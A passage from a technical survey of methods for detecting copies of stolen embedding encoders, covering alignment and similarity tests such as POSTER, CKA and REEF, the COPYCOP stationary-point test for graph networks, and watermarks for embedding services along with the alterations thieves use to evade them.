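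The references in the published experiments were all derived from the victim. For faces, Zhang and colleagues trained the original with different learning rates. For text, they added a small trainable network after the OpenAI encoder. If these references roughly keep the victim's coordinates, an alignment fitted to the victim also suits them fairly well, which reduces the bias. Every suspect in the reported trials was a copy, so the size of that reduction is unknown and POSTER's false positive rate is unmeasured. The bias is a reason to expect that rate to be high. Fitting a separate alignment for each reference model, and measuring all the distances on new inputs, would remove the asymmetry.

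### Shuffling, padding and uneven stretches

The mathematics of POSTER covers shuffling, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test it. Their definition of a rotation excludes the half of all shuffles that act as mirror images, but the estimate $VU^{\top}$ has no such restriction, so it recovers those too.

They didn't test padding either, and their formulas assume that both encoders return the same number of coordinates. A tester can append zeros to the victim's embeddings until the lengths match. The thief's padding and shuffling then amount to another rotation.

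The method cannot correct for an uneven stretch, which turns the sphere into an ellipsoid. The fitted radius then has no clear meaning, and no rotation can turn the ellipsoid back into a sphere.

### Fitting a general linear map

For uneven stretches the tester can drop the requirement that the map be a rotation and use ordinary linear regression. Kornblith and colleagues give the share of variance that such a fit explains. With the victim's centred embeddings in the rows of $X$ and the suspect's in the rows of $Y$, it is

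$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The direction matters. If the thief replaces $Y$ with $YA$ for an invertible $A$, the best $B$ becomes $A^{-1}B$ and the score stays the same. Predicting the suspect from the victim would lose this protection, because the thief could stretch the directions that the copy learned badly until they dominated the total.

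The extra freedom makes accidental agreement a bigger problem. If the suspect's embeddings have $n$ coordinates and are unrelated to the victim's, a regression fitted on $N$ inputs explains about $n/N$ of the variance on those inputs. That is 31% for 1,536 coordinates and 5,000 inputs, and 100% when $N \le n$. On new inputs, the regression would explain none of the variance for an unrelated suspect, but some of it for a real independent encoder, because independent encoders learn partly similar embeddings.

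Regression can also handle a thief who drops dimensions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Essence to Defense*, reduced OpenAI's text embeddings from 1,536 to 1,024 coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and trained the copy on the shorter vectors. To compare vectors of different lengths, they estimated a matrix $W$ that turns the copy's outputs $E'$ into the victim's embeddings $E$:

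$$W=(E')^{+}E$$

Here $(E')^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares solution. The matrix can't restore information in the 512 discarded directions, but those had the least variance. On SST2, a classifier trained on embeddings that carried the researchers' own watermark reached 93.4% accuracy with the reduction and 93.3% without it.

Li and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive the reduction. They fitted $W$ on training texts, looked for the watermark on separate texts, and detected four of the five watermarks they tried. Using separate texts guards against accidental agreement, but the targets in $E$ contained the watermark, so the fitted matrix may add some of it to embeddings that never had it. Putting an unwatermarked encoder through the same alignment would show whether this happens, but Li and colleagues report no such control.

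### How many paired outputs it takes

An affine map between two sets of embeddings with 2,048 coordinates has about 4.2 million unknowns. Each input sent to both encoders gives 2,048 equations, so 2,049 suitable inputs determine the map exactly if there is no error. A rotation has about half as many unknowns but needs nearly as many inputs, because each input shows how the rotation acts in only one direction. A shuffle of the coordinates needs far fewer inputs. If the values were copied without error, one input would be enough, provided that no two coordinates were equal, because the tester could sort both vectors and match the entries.

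Copies contain errors, which raise the number of output pairs needed for alignment. If the errors are random, a linear map fitted to $N$ pairs of $n$-coordinate outputs has a squared error on new inputs that exceeds the true map's by a fraction of roughly $n/(N-n)$. For 2,048 coordinates, fitting to 3,000 pairs would more than triple the true map's error, while fitting to 10,000 would add about a quarter. A useful alignment therefore takes several thousand queries rather than a few hundred.

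The closest experimental evidence comes from B4B, the defence in which a service transforms each customer's embeddings differently. Dubiński and colleagues designed it to limit how much any account can learn. The service divides the embedding space into 4,096 regions, counts how many each account's embeddings have reached, and adds noise that grows steeply with that count. An honest customer with one task reaches few regions and sees little noise, whereas a thief who queries widely soon gets very noisy embeddings. A thief would naturally respond by spreading the queries over several accounts, and the separate transformations guard against this.

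To combine the answers from different accounts, the thief has to map one set of outputs onto another, as the tester does. Dubiński and colleagues gave their simulated thief two accounts with 50,000 queries each. The thief used 10,000 inputs shared by both accounts to fit a linear conversion between their outputs, then trained a copy on the combined outputs. The table gives the copies' accuracy on CIFAR10 when the queries came from ImageNet and each account's outputs were altered with a different affine map.

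| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No defence, one account, 100,000 queries | 68.1% |
| B4B, one account, 50,000 queries | 35.7% |
| B4B, one account, 100,000 queries | 12.0% |
| B4B, two accounts, 50,000 queries each | 39.6% |
| B4B, six accounts, about 16,700 queries each | 26.6% |

The remapped embeddings were useful, since adding the second account raised accuracy by about four points over a single account with 50,000 queries. The noise caused most of the accuracy loss relative to no defence, because that loss was already present with one account, where there was nothing to remap. The experiment therefore doesn't show that affine maps are hard to undo with 10,000 pairs.

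Using more accounts hurts the thief because each account needs its own set of shared queries. If the thief has 100,000 queries in total, the shared sets for ten accounts would use them all and leave none for training the copy. A tester is better off because they need only enough queries to fit one map and measure the remaining distance.

### Comparing similarities without estimating the map

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids estimating the alteration. It compares the inner products among the victim's embeddings with those among the suspect's. With centred embeddings in the rows of $X$ and $Y$ as before, Kornblith and colleagues define the linear version as

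$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

The numerator of centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the victim's inner product times the suspect's. CKA is therefore the cosine between two lists of inner products, one from each encoder. It ranges from 0 to 1 and works even when the two encoders return different numbers of coordinates.

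For the example vectors $a=(3,4,0)$, $b=(0,4,3)$ and $c=(4,0,3)$, the inner products after centring are

$$XX^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}6.2&-1.8&-4.4\\-1.8&8.2&-6.4\\-4.4&-6.4&10.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Shuffling the coordinates, appending a zero and adding a constant vector all leave this matrix unchanged, so CKA is exactly 1. Doubling every embedding multiplies the matrix by 4, but CKA is a cosine, so it doesn't change. If the thief multiplies the first coordinate of the shuffled vectors by 10, however, CKA falls to 0.52.

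CKA is closely related to Procrustes alignment because both depend on the singular values of the matrix that POSTER decomposes. CKA's numerator is the sum of their squares, while the similarity after the best rotation depends on their sum. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that a high linear CKA implies a high similarity after Procrustes alignment with scaling, and that duplicating coordinates can change CKA. A thief who pads the embeddings with 99 extra copies of one coordinate, instead of zeros, changes every inner product exactly as multiplying that coordinate by 10 would.

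The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes an experiment in which researchers moved a single point in one of two identical sets of embeddings. This brought CKA almost to zero without making the classes harder to separate. A thief could try to exploit this by returning extreme vectors for a few unusual inputs. A tester should therefore check for outliers, or see whether the score changes when they leave out a few inputs.

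### REEF and its retests

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses CKA to decide whether one language model descends from another. It feeds both models 200 statements from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, and compares their activations at layer 18. The tester can get the suspect's activations if its maker has published the weights, but not if the maker only sells answers. For an encoder, a tester could apply CKA to the returned embeddings instead, since the thief has trained the copy to match them.

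With Llama-2-7b as the victim, models derived from it had an average CKA of 0.9585 across layers, compared with 0.2361 for unrelated models. A descendant trained on 700 billion further tokens still scored 0.9962. Smaller descendants, with 2,048 or 2,560 activations per layer instead of 4,096, all scored above 0.92. Shuffling the coordinates, or multiplying them all by 0.8, left the score at 1.0000. The accompanying theorem covers these two changes but not stretching each coordinate by a different amount.

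Unlike an extracted copy, nearly all these descendants inherited the victim's weights. The closest case to extraction is Fusellm-7b, which started from Llama-2-7b and learned from the output probabilities of two other models. It scored 0.9996 against Llama-2-7b but only 0.67 and 0.62 against the other two. Zhang, Liu and colleagues count these as successful identifications. That is convincing only if unrelated models reliably score much lower, but later tests found that they often don't.

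*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, by Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), identified an upward bias in CKA when there are few inputs and many coordinates. The bias arises for the same reason that a rotation can match two small sets of unrelated vectors. If the vectors in each set are nearly at right angles to one another, both matrices of inner products are close to a multiple of the identity and so resemble each other. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with $n$ coordinates and $N$ inputs, CKA is about $n/(n+N)$. With 200 inputs and 8,192 coordinates that is 0.976, the value Tang and colleagues measured. A corrected version, which leaves out each input's inner product with itself, gave 0.001. Without the correction, a tester comparing embeddings with 1,536 coordinates would need about 29,000 inputs to bring the score for random vectors down to 0.05.

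The bias is smaller for real activations because they vary mostly in a few directions, and removing it doesn't solve the problem. Tang and colleagues applied REEF to seven pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.718 and related pairs 0.843. The correction lowered these averages to 0.646 and 0.801, but the two groups still overlapped. Qwen3-1.7b's base model scored higher with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7b (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

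The choice of inputs also affects the result. *SELF* (2025) compared Llama-2-7b with seven unrelated models on five datasets. The scores varied widely, reaching 0.6783 on film reviews. A threshold calibrated on one dataset can therefore produce false positives on another.

REEF did better in a larger retest. In *Beyond QA Matching*, a 2026 comparison of fingerprinting methods, it had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 on 34 language models, although it ranked the right candidate first in only 15 of 22 cases. The version tested there divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing CKA. This cancels any stretch applied to individual coordinates, including the tenfold one in the example, but it also makes the score depend on the choice of coordinates, so a rotation no longer leaves the score exactly unchanged.

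## Testing which input changes leave an embedding unmoved

A tester who aligns two sets of embeddings has to guess what kind of alteration the thief used, and a wrong guess can hide the copy. COPYCOP, which Nandakumar and Chakrabarti published in May 2026, doesn't require this guess. It finds small input changes that leave the victim's embedding unchanged, then checks whether they also leave the suspect's unchanged. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti designed it for graph neural networks and tested it only on those.

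A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each node has a vector of numbers called its features. Each layer of a graph neural network updates every node's vector by combining it with those of its neighbours. After three layers, a node's embedding depends on everything within three steps of it. Architectures differ mainly in how they combine the vectors. As Waheed and colleagues explain, GraphSAGE averages the neighbours' vectors, while GIN adds them up.

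### Stationary points

A stationary point consists of a graph, one of its nodes and a direction $w$ in which to change that node's features. Let $h(x)$ be the node's embedding when its features are $x$ and the rest of the graph stays fixed. The point is stationary if

$$\nabla_w h(x)=\lim_{\tau\to0}\frac{h(x+\tau w)-h(x)}{\tau}=0$$

At a stationary point, the embedding can still move, but only by an amount proportional to the square of the nudge. For example, in a toy encoder with two features, $h(x_1,x_2)=((x_1-1)^2+x_2,\;3x_2)$, increasing $x_1$ by 0.1 moves the embedding by 0.21 from $x_1=2$, but by only 0.01 from the stationary point $x_1=1$.

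If an input change doesn't move an embedding, it doesn't move any function of that embedding either. By the chain-rule argument given earlier, a stationary point stays stationary after any smooth alteration, and new stationary points appear only if the alteration cancels movement in some direction. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti rule this out by assuming that the alteration is locally invertible. Rotation, translation, non-zero scaling, projection to more dimensions and any combination of these satisfy the assumption.

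Detection relies mainly on the victim's stationary points surviving in the copy, because the tester starts from those points. The assumption rules out degenerate cases, such as a copy that returns the same vector for every input, which makes every input a stationary point. It also rules out copies that drop coordinates, but COPYCOP might still catch such a copy, since the victim's stationary points survive. The published tests don't include that case.

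### Finding the points and scoring the suspect

The owner can search for stationary points on the victim before contacting the suspect's operator. The search starts from a realistic graph with features $X_0$, a random node and a random direction. It leaves the edges alone and adjusts the features $X$ to minimise

$$\frac{\|\nabla_w h(X)\|}{\|h(X)\|}+\lambda\,\frac{\|X-X_0\|}{\|X_0\|}$$

The first term is the relative movement of the embedding. The second keeps the graph close to the realistic one, so that the query doesn't look suspicious. Each search yields new points, so a leaked set doesn't spoil later tests.

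For each point $t$, the tester sends the suspect the graph before and after a nudge of size $\delta$ and computes the relative movement $q(t)$. The score $\beta$ compares the average movement at the victim's stationary points with the average at random points:

$$q(t)=\frac{\|h(x+\delta w)-h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|},\qquad \beta=\frac{\text{average } q \text{ at stationary points}}{\text{average } q \text{ at random points}}$$

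A copy should have a $\beta$ near 0. An independent encoder's embedding should move about as much at the victim's stationary points as at random points, which gives a $\beta$ near 1. The experiments use a more stable variant that ranks the movement at each stationary point among the movements at random points and averages the percentiles. Copies should score near 0 and independent encoders near 50.

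The test needs few queries. Suppose that a stolen copy keeps all of the victim's stationary points and that an independent encoder shares at most 90% of them. The independent encoder then has at most a $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%, chance of sharing all of 40 randomly chosen stationary points. In the experiments, 20 to 40 stationary points were enough for nearly the best results. With an equal number of random points and two queries per point, the test takes 80 to 160 queries, compared with several thousand for a good alignment.

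### Results on unaltered copies

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti used 14 datasets, including molecules, citations, financial networks and small images converted into graphs. They trained five architectures on each dataset, with two splits of the data. They used each model in turn as the victim and treated the others as independent encoders. The copies could have a different architecture from the victim's.

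Nandakumar and Chakrabarti compared COPYCOP with *PreGIP*, a watermark for graph encoders designed by Dai, Lin and Wang (2024). PreGIP trains the encoder to have the kind of insensitivity that COPYCOP looks for. The owner generates pairs of dissimilar random graphs, 20 pairs in most experiments, and adds a term to the training loss that pulls the two embeddings in each pair together. A second term keeps these embeddings away from those of real graphs. The owner then checks whether a suspect classifier gives both graphs in each pair the same label. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti adapted this check to embeddings by dividing the average distance within watermark pairs by the average distance between random pairs of graphs.

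The table gives the AUC for each victim architecture, averaged over the 14 datasets.

| Victim | COPYCOP | PreGIP |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| MixHop | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| GIN | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| ARMA | 0.89 | 0.76 |

PreGIP does poorly here because the thief queries the victim with ordinary graphs, so the copy never learns to embed the watermark graphs. Dai and colleagues built it to catch people who take the encoder itself and fine-tune it. In that setting its AUC was between 0.895 and 0.99 on three datasets, but they didn't test it against extraction.

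Some of the individual results behind the averages are weak. COPYCOP's AUC was only 0.64 for GraphSAGE victims on HIV and DBLP, while PreGIP scored 1.00 on both datasets. Each individual figure also seems to rest on very few trials, which makes the averages more reliable. All of COPYCOP's AUCs are multiples of 1/14 or 1/18, to two decimal places. This suggests 14 or 18 comparisons between a copy and an independent encoder, too few for a single perfect score to mean much.

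### Results on altered copies

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti compared the scores of a copy and an independent encoder to decide which was the copy, then altered the copy's outputs and counted how often the decision changed. They also ran GrOVe, the small network trained on squared differences between coordinates. The entries are percentages of changed decisions, from the least to the most affected victim architecture.

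| Alteration | COPYCOP | PreGIP | GrOVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 0 | 0 | 0–15 |
| Rotation | 0 | 0 | 0–16 |
| Rotation, scaling by 5 | 0 | 0 | 0–48 |
| Projection to five times the dimensions, rotation, scaling by 5 | 0 | 0 | inapplicable |
| Random square matrix | 1–2 | 1–7 | 0–35 |
| Random square matrix, then uneven scaling | 1–3 | 2–7 | 7–53 |
| Tanh | 0–5 | 8–48 | 0–1 |
| Sigmoid | 2–21 | 2–43 | 0 |
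| Cube | 5–17 | 9–77 | 0–21 |
| Exponential | 9–40 | 11–77 | 0–27 |
| Adding 1 to 10 to each coordinate | 3–26 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaling to length 1 | 0–6 | 15–57 | 0–7 |

A low percentage means that the alteration made little difference, even if the original decision was wrong. PreGIP can therefore have zeros here and still have poor AUCs. Its percentages are zero because its score is a ratio of distances between the suspect's own embeddings, and rotating the embeddings, scaling them uniformly or adding a constant to them does not change that ratio.

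The paper's summary makes GrOVe look worse than it is. Averaged over all 20 alterations in the full experiment, GrOVe's decisions changed in 15% to 26% of cases, depending on the architecture, compared with 1% to 10% for COPYCOP. But GrOVe cannot handle the three alterations that change the number of coordinates, and the average counts each of these as a 100% failure, which adds 15 percentage points. Over the other 17 alterations, both methods average 7.1%. GrOVe's decisions changed less often than COPYCOP's for GCN and MixHop, but more often for GIN and GraphSAGE.

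An owner who expects padding or projection has good reason to prefer COPYCOP, but the choice is less clear for other alterations. The paper doesn't report GrOVe's AUC on these copies, and GrOVe missed no unaltered copies in Waheed and colleagues' own tests. However, GrOVe's zeros for added constants are odd, because adding 10 to a coordinate that matched the victim's raises the squared difference from 0 to 100, which should make a copy look independent.

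### Why exponentials and added constants cause trouble

Neither alteration would matter at a perfectly stationary point, because zero movement stays zero. But the search finds points that are only nearly stationary, and the copy reproduces them with some error. Both alterations change how much this remaining movement counts.

Adding a constant to the embedding leaves its movement, the numerator of $q$, unchanged but alters its length, the denominator. The search minimises this ratio, which it can do by lengthening the embedding as well as by reducing its movement. Suppose an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.1 at a supposed stationary point, and one of length 1 moves by 0.1 at a random point. The values of $q$ are 0.01 and 0.1. If the thief adds a constant vector of length 1,000, both values become about 0.0001, and $q$ can no longer be used to tell the two points apart.

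A tester could probably fix this by leaving out the division by length in both the search and $q$. Uniform scaling would still cancel in $\beta$, and added constants would no longer have an effect. COPYCOP now works well when a thief rescales each embedding to length 1, but it might work less well after this change.

The exponential is harder to deal with. It multiplies a small movement in coordinate $j$ by $e^{h_j}$, which is 1 for a coordinate of 0 and 148 for a coordinate of 5. A tiny leftover movement at a stationary point can therefore grow larger than an ordinary movement at a random point. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti's bound for copies has the form

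$$\beta\le K\left(\frac{C}{c}\right)^2\max\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\delta},\,\delta\right)$$

where $K$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is the copying error, and the alteration multiplies distances by at least $c$ and at most $C$. For an exponential on coordinates between 0 and 5, $(C/c)^2$ is about 22,000, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound also shows how close the copy has to be. The nudge $\delta$ must be small but larger than the copying error $\epsilon$, and the best compromise, $\delta\approx\sqrt\epsilon$, gives a bound proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. The copies of OpenAI's text encoder in the POSTER tests had errors of about 0.15 on vectors of length 1, which makes $\sqrt\epsilon$ about 0.4. The bound is pessimistic because it allows the error to change completely between an input and its nudged version. A smooth copy's errors usually change much less, and the results on graphs are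 correspondingly better than the bound suggests.

### Noise, pruning and further training

To disrupt the test, a thief's added noise only has to be large compared with the effect of a small nudge, so it need not damage the product, although Nandakumar and Chakrabarti argue that it will. Suppose that a nudge at a random point moves the embedding by 1% of its length, and the thief adds independent noise of that size to every answer. The noise in the difference between two answers is then about 1.4%, so $q$ is roughly 1.4% at stationary points and 1.7% at random ones. This raises $\beta$ from near 0 to about 0.8 and probably has a negligible effect on customers.

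The tester can counter added noise by using larger nudges or by repeating each query and averaging the answers. Averaging fails if the thief computes the noise from the input, because the same query then always gets the same noise. In that case the tester needs many more points to detect the smaller difference. The paper reports no tests with added noise, only tests with pruning and fine-tuning as substitutes.

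COPYCOP does well against both pruning and fine-tuning. Its AUC held up until the thief had set about 40% of the copy's weights to zero, or 70% for GIN. Fine-tuning on a small labelled dataset barely affected the AUC, even when it continued after the copy's accuracy had stopped improving. Dataset inference, by contrast, failed to detect a copy after 25 passes of further training.

A thief who logs queries can also work out which node and direction make a graph stationary, though Nandakumar and Chakrabarti say the thief can't. The tester sends each graph twice, before and after the nudge, and subtracting one from the other reveals both the node and the direction. The copy could then return a slightly different vector whenever a query nearly repeats an earlier one. Splitting the pairs between two customer accounts would make this harder.

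### Do independent encoders ignore different things?

COPYCOP also assumes that independent encoders have different stationary points. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti expect this because separately trained models settle on different solutions, and most of the independent encoders they tested scored around 50. They pool results across different architectures and random starts, so they don't give a separate result for the hardest case, an independent encoder with the victim's architecture and training data.

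Research on "metamers", different inputs that a network represents almost identically, gives some indirect evidence. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated metamers with six graph architectures and retrained each architecture on the others' metamers. They conclude that graph networks share some insensitivities and differ in others. Their accuracy figures suggest a good deal of sharing, because the largest drop on a citation network was from 75.8% to 71.1%.

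In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) compared image classifiers trained on CIFAR10 from different random starts. They built metamers for one network, which are altered images that it represents almost identically to the originals, and used CKA to measure how similarly another network represented the metamers and their originals. A score of 1 would mean that the second network ignored the same changes. Networks with ordinary training scored about 0.6, although comparing their outputs directly with CKA gave 0.967. Testing which changes the networks ignored therefore distinguished them much better than comparing their outputs.

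The score rose to about 0.94 with adversarial training, so COPYCOP might produce more false positives when the encoders were trained that way. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Other networks usually failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of ordinary image models, including self-supervised ones, but recognised more of those from adversarially trained models.

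A COPYCOP tester may be able to get round this by looking for small input changes that leave the victim's embedding unmoved but move the embeddings of several known independent encoders. When Nanda and colleagues similarly chose metamers to provoke a difference in the second network, the score fell below 0.1 for both kinds of training.

### Extending the test to images and text

The encoders in the COPYCOP experiments return only 8 to 64 numbers, and finding each stationary point takes longer as that count grows. A typical image encoder returns 2,048, but its owner could avoid the search. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 150,528 numbers, so at almost every image the embedding is stationary in at least 148,480 independent directions, which the owner can calculate from the encoder's derivatives. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026), which studies how small a nudge must be for image encoders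 to respond linearly, notes that these derivatives exist at almost every input for the networks it considers.

A copy may not ignore the same input changes as the victim. Most of these changes look like faint random noise, which a thief's query photographs rarely contain, so training on those queries doesn't force the copy to respond to noise as the victim does. Contrastive training teaches every encoder to ignore more natural changes, such as a slight shift in colour, so ignoring them is weak evidence of copying. The test would need changes that the victim ignores by accident and that the copy learns to ignore from the thief's queries. No published experiment has shown how common such changes are.

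Text adds another obstacle because a word cannot change by a small amount. For graphs with whole-number features, COPYCOP changes one feature by 1. Its AUC was 1.00 for every architecture on one such dataset, but as low as 0.64 on another.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents ZeroPrint, a method for fingerprinting language models that return text. ZeroPrint replaces words in prompts with near-synonyms, converts the prompts and answers to embeddings with the tester's own encoder, and estimates a matrix that relates changes in the prompt to changes in the answer. A high correlation between two models' matrices suggests common descent. With 200 queries per model, ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.720 on a benchmark of 149 models and identified 37% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%.

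A text encoder should be easier to test than a chatbot, since it returns a vector directly and normally gives the same output each time for the same input. Correlating two encoders' matrices entry by entry would fail if the thief had shuffled the outputs, but COPYCOP's test of whether the embedding moves at all would still work. The owner could try many word substitutions on the victim and keep those that barely move its embedding. Substitutions that change the meaning would be better evidence than synonyms, which should barely move any good encoder's embedding.

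## Watermarks added to the embeddings a service returns

COPYCOP looks for quirks that a copy happens to pick up from its victim. An owner can instead plant a watermark deliberately, by having the service slightly change some of the embeddings it returns according to a secret rule. A copy trained on those embeddings learns the rule too. Some other watermarks are trained into the encoder's weights, but this kind leaves the encoder unchanged.

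### EmbMarker

Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, introduced the first watermark of this kind for text embedding services, EmbMarker. The owner picks 20 trigger words at random from those with a frequency of 0.5% to 1% in a large general corpus, and a secret target vector $e_t$. When a customer's text contains triggers, the service pulls its embedding $e_o$ towards the target:

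$$e_p=\frac{(1-Q)\,e_o+Q\,e_t}{\|(1-Q)\,e_o+Q\,e_t\|},\qquad Q=\frac{\min(\text{number of different triggers in the text},\,m)}{m}$$

Texts without triggers get their normal embeddings. With $m=4$, a text with one trigger gets a mix of three parts its own embedding and one part target, and a text with four triggers gets the target itself.

The watermark uses moderately common words as triggers. A thief's queries may never include a very rare word, in which case the copy learns nothing about it, and very common words would distort too many customers' embeddings. In the published tests, the watermark lowered accuracy only slightly. For example, a classifier for SST2, the film-review task, reached 93.55% accuracy with the watermark and 93.76% without it.

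To test a suspect, the owner sends it some texts that consist of four trigger words and others that consist of four non-trigger words. If $B$ is the first set and $N$ the second, the basic statistic is the difference in average cosine with the target:

$$\Delta_{\cos}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\cos(e_i,e_t)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\cos(e_j,e_t)$$

The p-value comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the two whole distributions of cosines. Its statistic is

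$$D=\max_x|F_B(x)-F_N(x)|$$

where $F_B(x)$ and $F_N(x)$ are the shares of cosines in each set that are no larger than $x$. Peng and colleagues declare theft when the p-value is below 0.005. They also report the difference in average squared distance, but for vectors of length 1 this is always $-2\Delta_{\cos}$, so it adds no evidence.

Copies of an OpenAI text encoder carried the watermark on all four datasets. The difference was 0.041 on SST2 and 0.129 on AG News, with p-values below 0.00001. The difference stayed within 0.008 of zero for copies made from unmarked embeddings. The copies also learned to combine triggers, so texts with four triggers gave a strong signal even when no text in the thief's queries had that many.

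### Other places to put the mark

EmbMarker pulls every marked embedding towards the same vector, which gives a thief something to look for. Shetty, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *WARDEN*, showed how to find and remove that vector, and proposed using several. WARDEN divides the trigger words among $R$ secret targets $w_1,\dots,w_R$ and returns

$$e_p=\mathrm{Norm}\Big(\big(1-\textstyle\sum_r\lambda_r\big)e_o+\sum_r\lambda_r w_r\Big)$$

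where $\lambda_r$ grows with the number of triggers from the $r$-th group and Norm rescales a vector to length 1. The owner runs EmbMarker's test once for each target and keeps the smallest p-value.

*Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes ESpeW, which overwrites coordinates instead of mixing whole vectors. If a text contains a trigger, the service replaces the coordinates of its embedding that are closest to zero with the target's values at the same positions. These positions differ from text to text, so the marked embeddings share no single direction. Replacing about 15% of the coordinates was enough for detection on SST2, and the watermark lowers the average cosine similarity to the original embeddings by less than 1%.

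Shetty, Xu and Lau (2024), in *WET*, dispensed with triggers and marked every output with a secret matrix $T$:

$$e_p=\frac{Te_o}{\|Te_o\|}$$

The matrix $T$ makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of 25 old ones. Each row of $T$ is the row above shifted by one place, which generally makes the matrix easy to invert accurately. To test a suspect, the owner multiplies the suspect's embedding of a text by the inverse of $T$, then computes the cosine similarity between the result and the victim's original embedding of the same text. If the suspect is a copy, the similarity is so high that a single text can be enough to detect it.

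RegionMarker, by Yang and colleagues, uses a text's meaning as the trigger. The service reduces each embedding to four dimensions with principal component analysis, and four planes divide that space into 16 regions. The service secretly marks about three of them and assigns each its own target text. For a text in marked region $r$, it returns $\mathrm{Norm}(0.8\,e_o+0.2\,w_r)$, where $e_o$ is the original embedding and $w_r$ is the embedding of that region's target text. The test compares texts from each marked region with texts from unmarked ones and again uses the smallest p-value.

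SemMark, which Li and colleagues published in December 2025, also marks regions of meaning but has no fixed targets. A small neural network $M$ computes a separate mark $M(e_o)$ from each embedding $e_o$, giving similar texts similar marks. The service mixes the mark in more strongly when an embedding lies far from its neighbours, where a change is harder to notice. To test a suspect, the owner sends it ordinary texts and computes the cosine between each returned embedding and $M(e_o)$. Training keeps the cosine between $e_o$ and $M(e_o)$ near one fixed value for all texts, so a copy that never learned the mark should give similar cosines inside and outside the marked regions.

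### Weakening the mark before training

A thief who suspects a watermark can try to remove it from the purchased embeddings before training on them. To attack EmbMarker, Shetty, Teng and colleagues grouped the embeddings into clusters and compared them with those of an unmarked public encoder. Pairs of texts whose similarity differs unusually between the two encoders are likely to carry the mark, so the thief removes the main directions their embeddings share. On SST2 this cut $\Delta_{\cos}$ from 0.036 to 0.010 and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

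Having several targets helps only sometimes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, WARDEN's mark survived this removal on SST2 and MIND but not on AG News or Enron Spam. ESpeW's mark survived at every strength Wang and colleagues tried on SST2, and the strongest removal lowered the thief's accuracy from 93.5% to 73.6%. A moderately strong removal even raised ESpeW's $\Delta_{\cos}$ from 0.065 to 0.65, probably because it strips out ordinary meaning and leaves the mark as a larger share of what remains.

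Shetty, Xu and Lau introduced paraphrasing, a method that doesn't require the thief to find the mark. The thief rewrites each text in several ways, buys embeddings for all the versions and trains the copy to return their average for the original text. In a simplified model, Shetty, Xu and Lau assume that each word has a 0.5% chance of being a trigger, so a 50-word text has a $1-0.995^{50}$, or 22%, chance of containing one. If each rewrite has the same chance, averaging leaves the total pull towards the target unchanged but spreads it thinly over many texts. Training then gives the copy little signal linking the pull to the trigger words.

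On Enron Spam, paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 reduced WARDEN's AUC from 97.4% to 68.9%. This AUC measures how well the test separates trigger texts from other texts within one copy, not how well it separates copies from independent encoders. The AUC stayed at 100% on AG News, whose texts are about four times as long as SST2's, so their paraphrases often contain triggers too. WET's watermark remained detectable on all four datasets because the average of several transformed embeddings is the transform of an average. RegionMarker's remained detectable because a reworded text usually stays in the same region.

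### Altering the copy's outputs

Both methods require extra work from the thief before training, and paraphrasing also requires extra queries, while rearranging the coordinates takes almost no work. Yang and colleagues tested SST2 copies under the 100-place shift and the cut to 1,024 coordinates described earlier. The table gives $\Delta_{\cos}$, with the p-value in brackets. For WET, $\Delta_{\cos}$ compares embeddings that carry the owner's matrix with a contrast set.

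| Watermark | No alteration | Shifted | Dimensions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARDEN | 0.044 (< 0.0001) | 0.023 (< 0.001) | 0.031 (< 0.00001) |
| ESpeW | 0.065 (< $10^{-10}$) | 0.013 (< 0.003) | 0.018 (< 0.001) |
| WET | 0.896 (< $10^{-10}$) | −0.006 (> 0.46) | test cannot run |
| RegionMarker | 0.119 (< 0.0001) | 0.028 (< 0.003) | 0.023 (< 0.004) |

WET has by far the strongest signal in an unaltered copy, but no signal after a shift. Its AUC was still 100% when Shetty, Xu and Lau added enough noise to lower SST2 accuracy from about 93% to 84%. A watermark that survives damaging alterations can therefore still fail after a harmless one, such as a shift.

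RegionMarker also detected SST2 copies after a random shuffle, tanh and a random projection, with differences of 0.032 to 0.038 and p-values below 0.001. It still detected copies when the thief trained them further on texts from any of the other three datasets.

### Stored targets and re-sent targets

These results seem to contradict the proof, in Zhang and colleagues' paper on the alignment method POSTER, that rotation breaks EmbMarker. Three watermarks that rely on target vectors survived a shift, which is a kind of rotation in the wide sense used here. The apparent contradiction arises because the proof and the experiments concern different tests.

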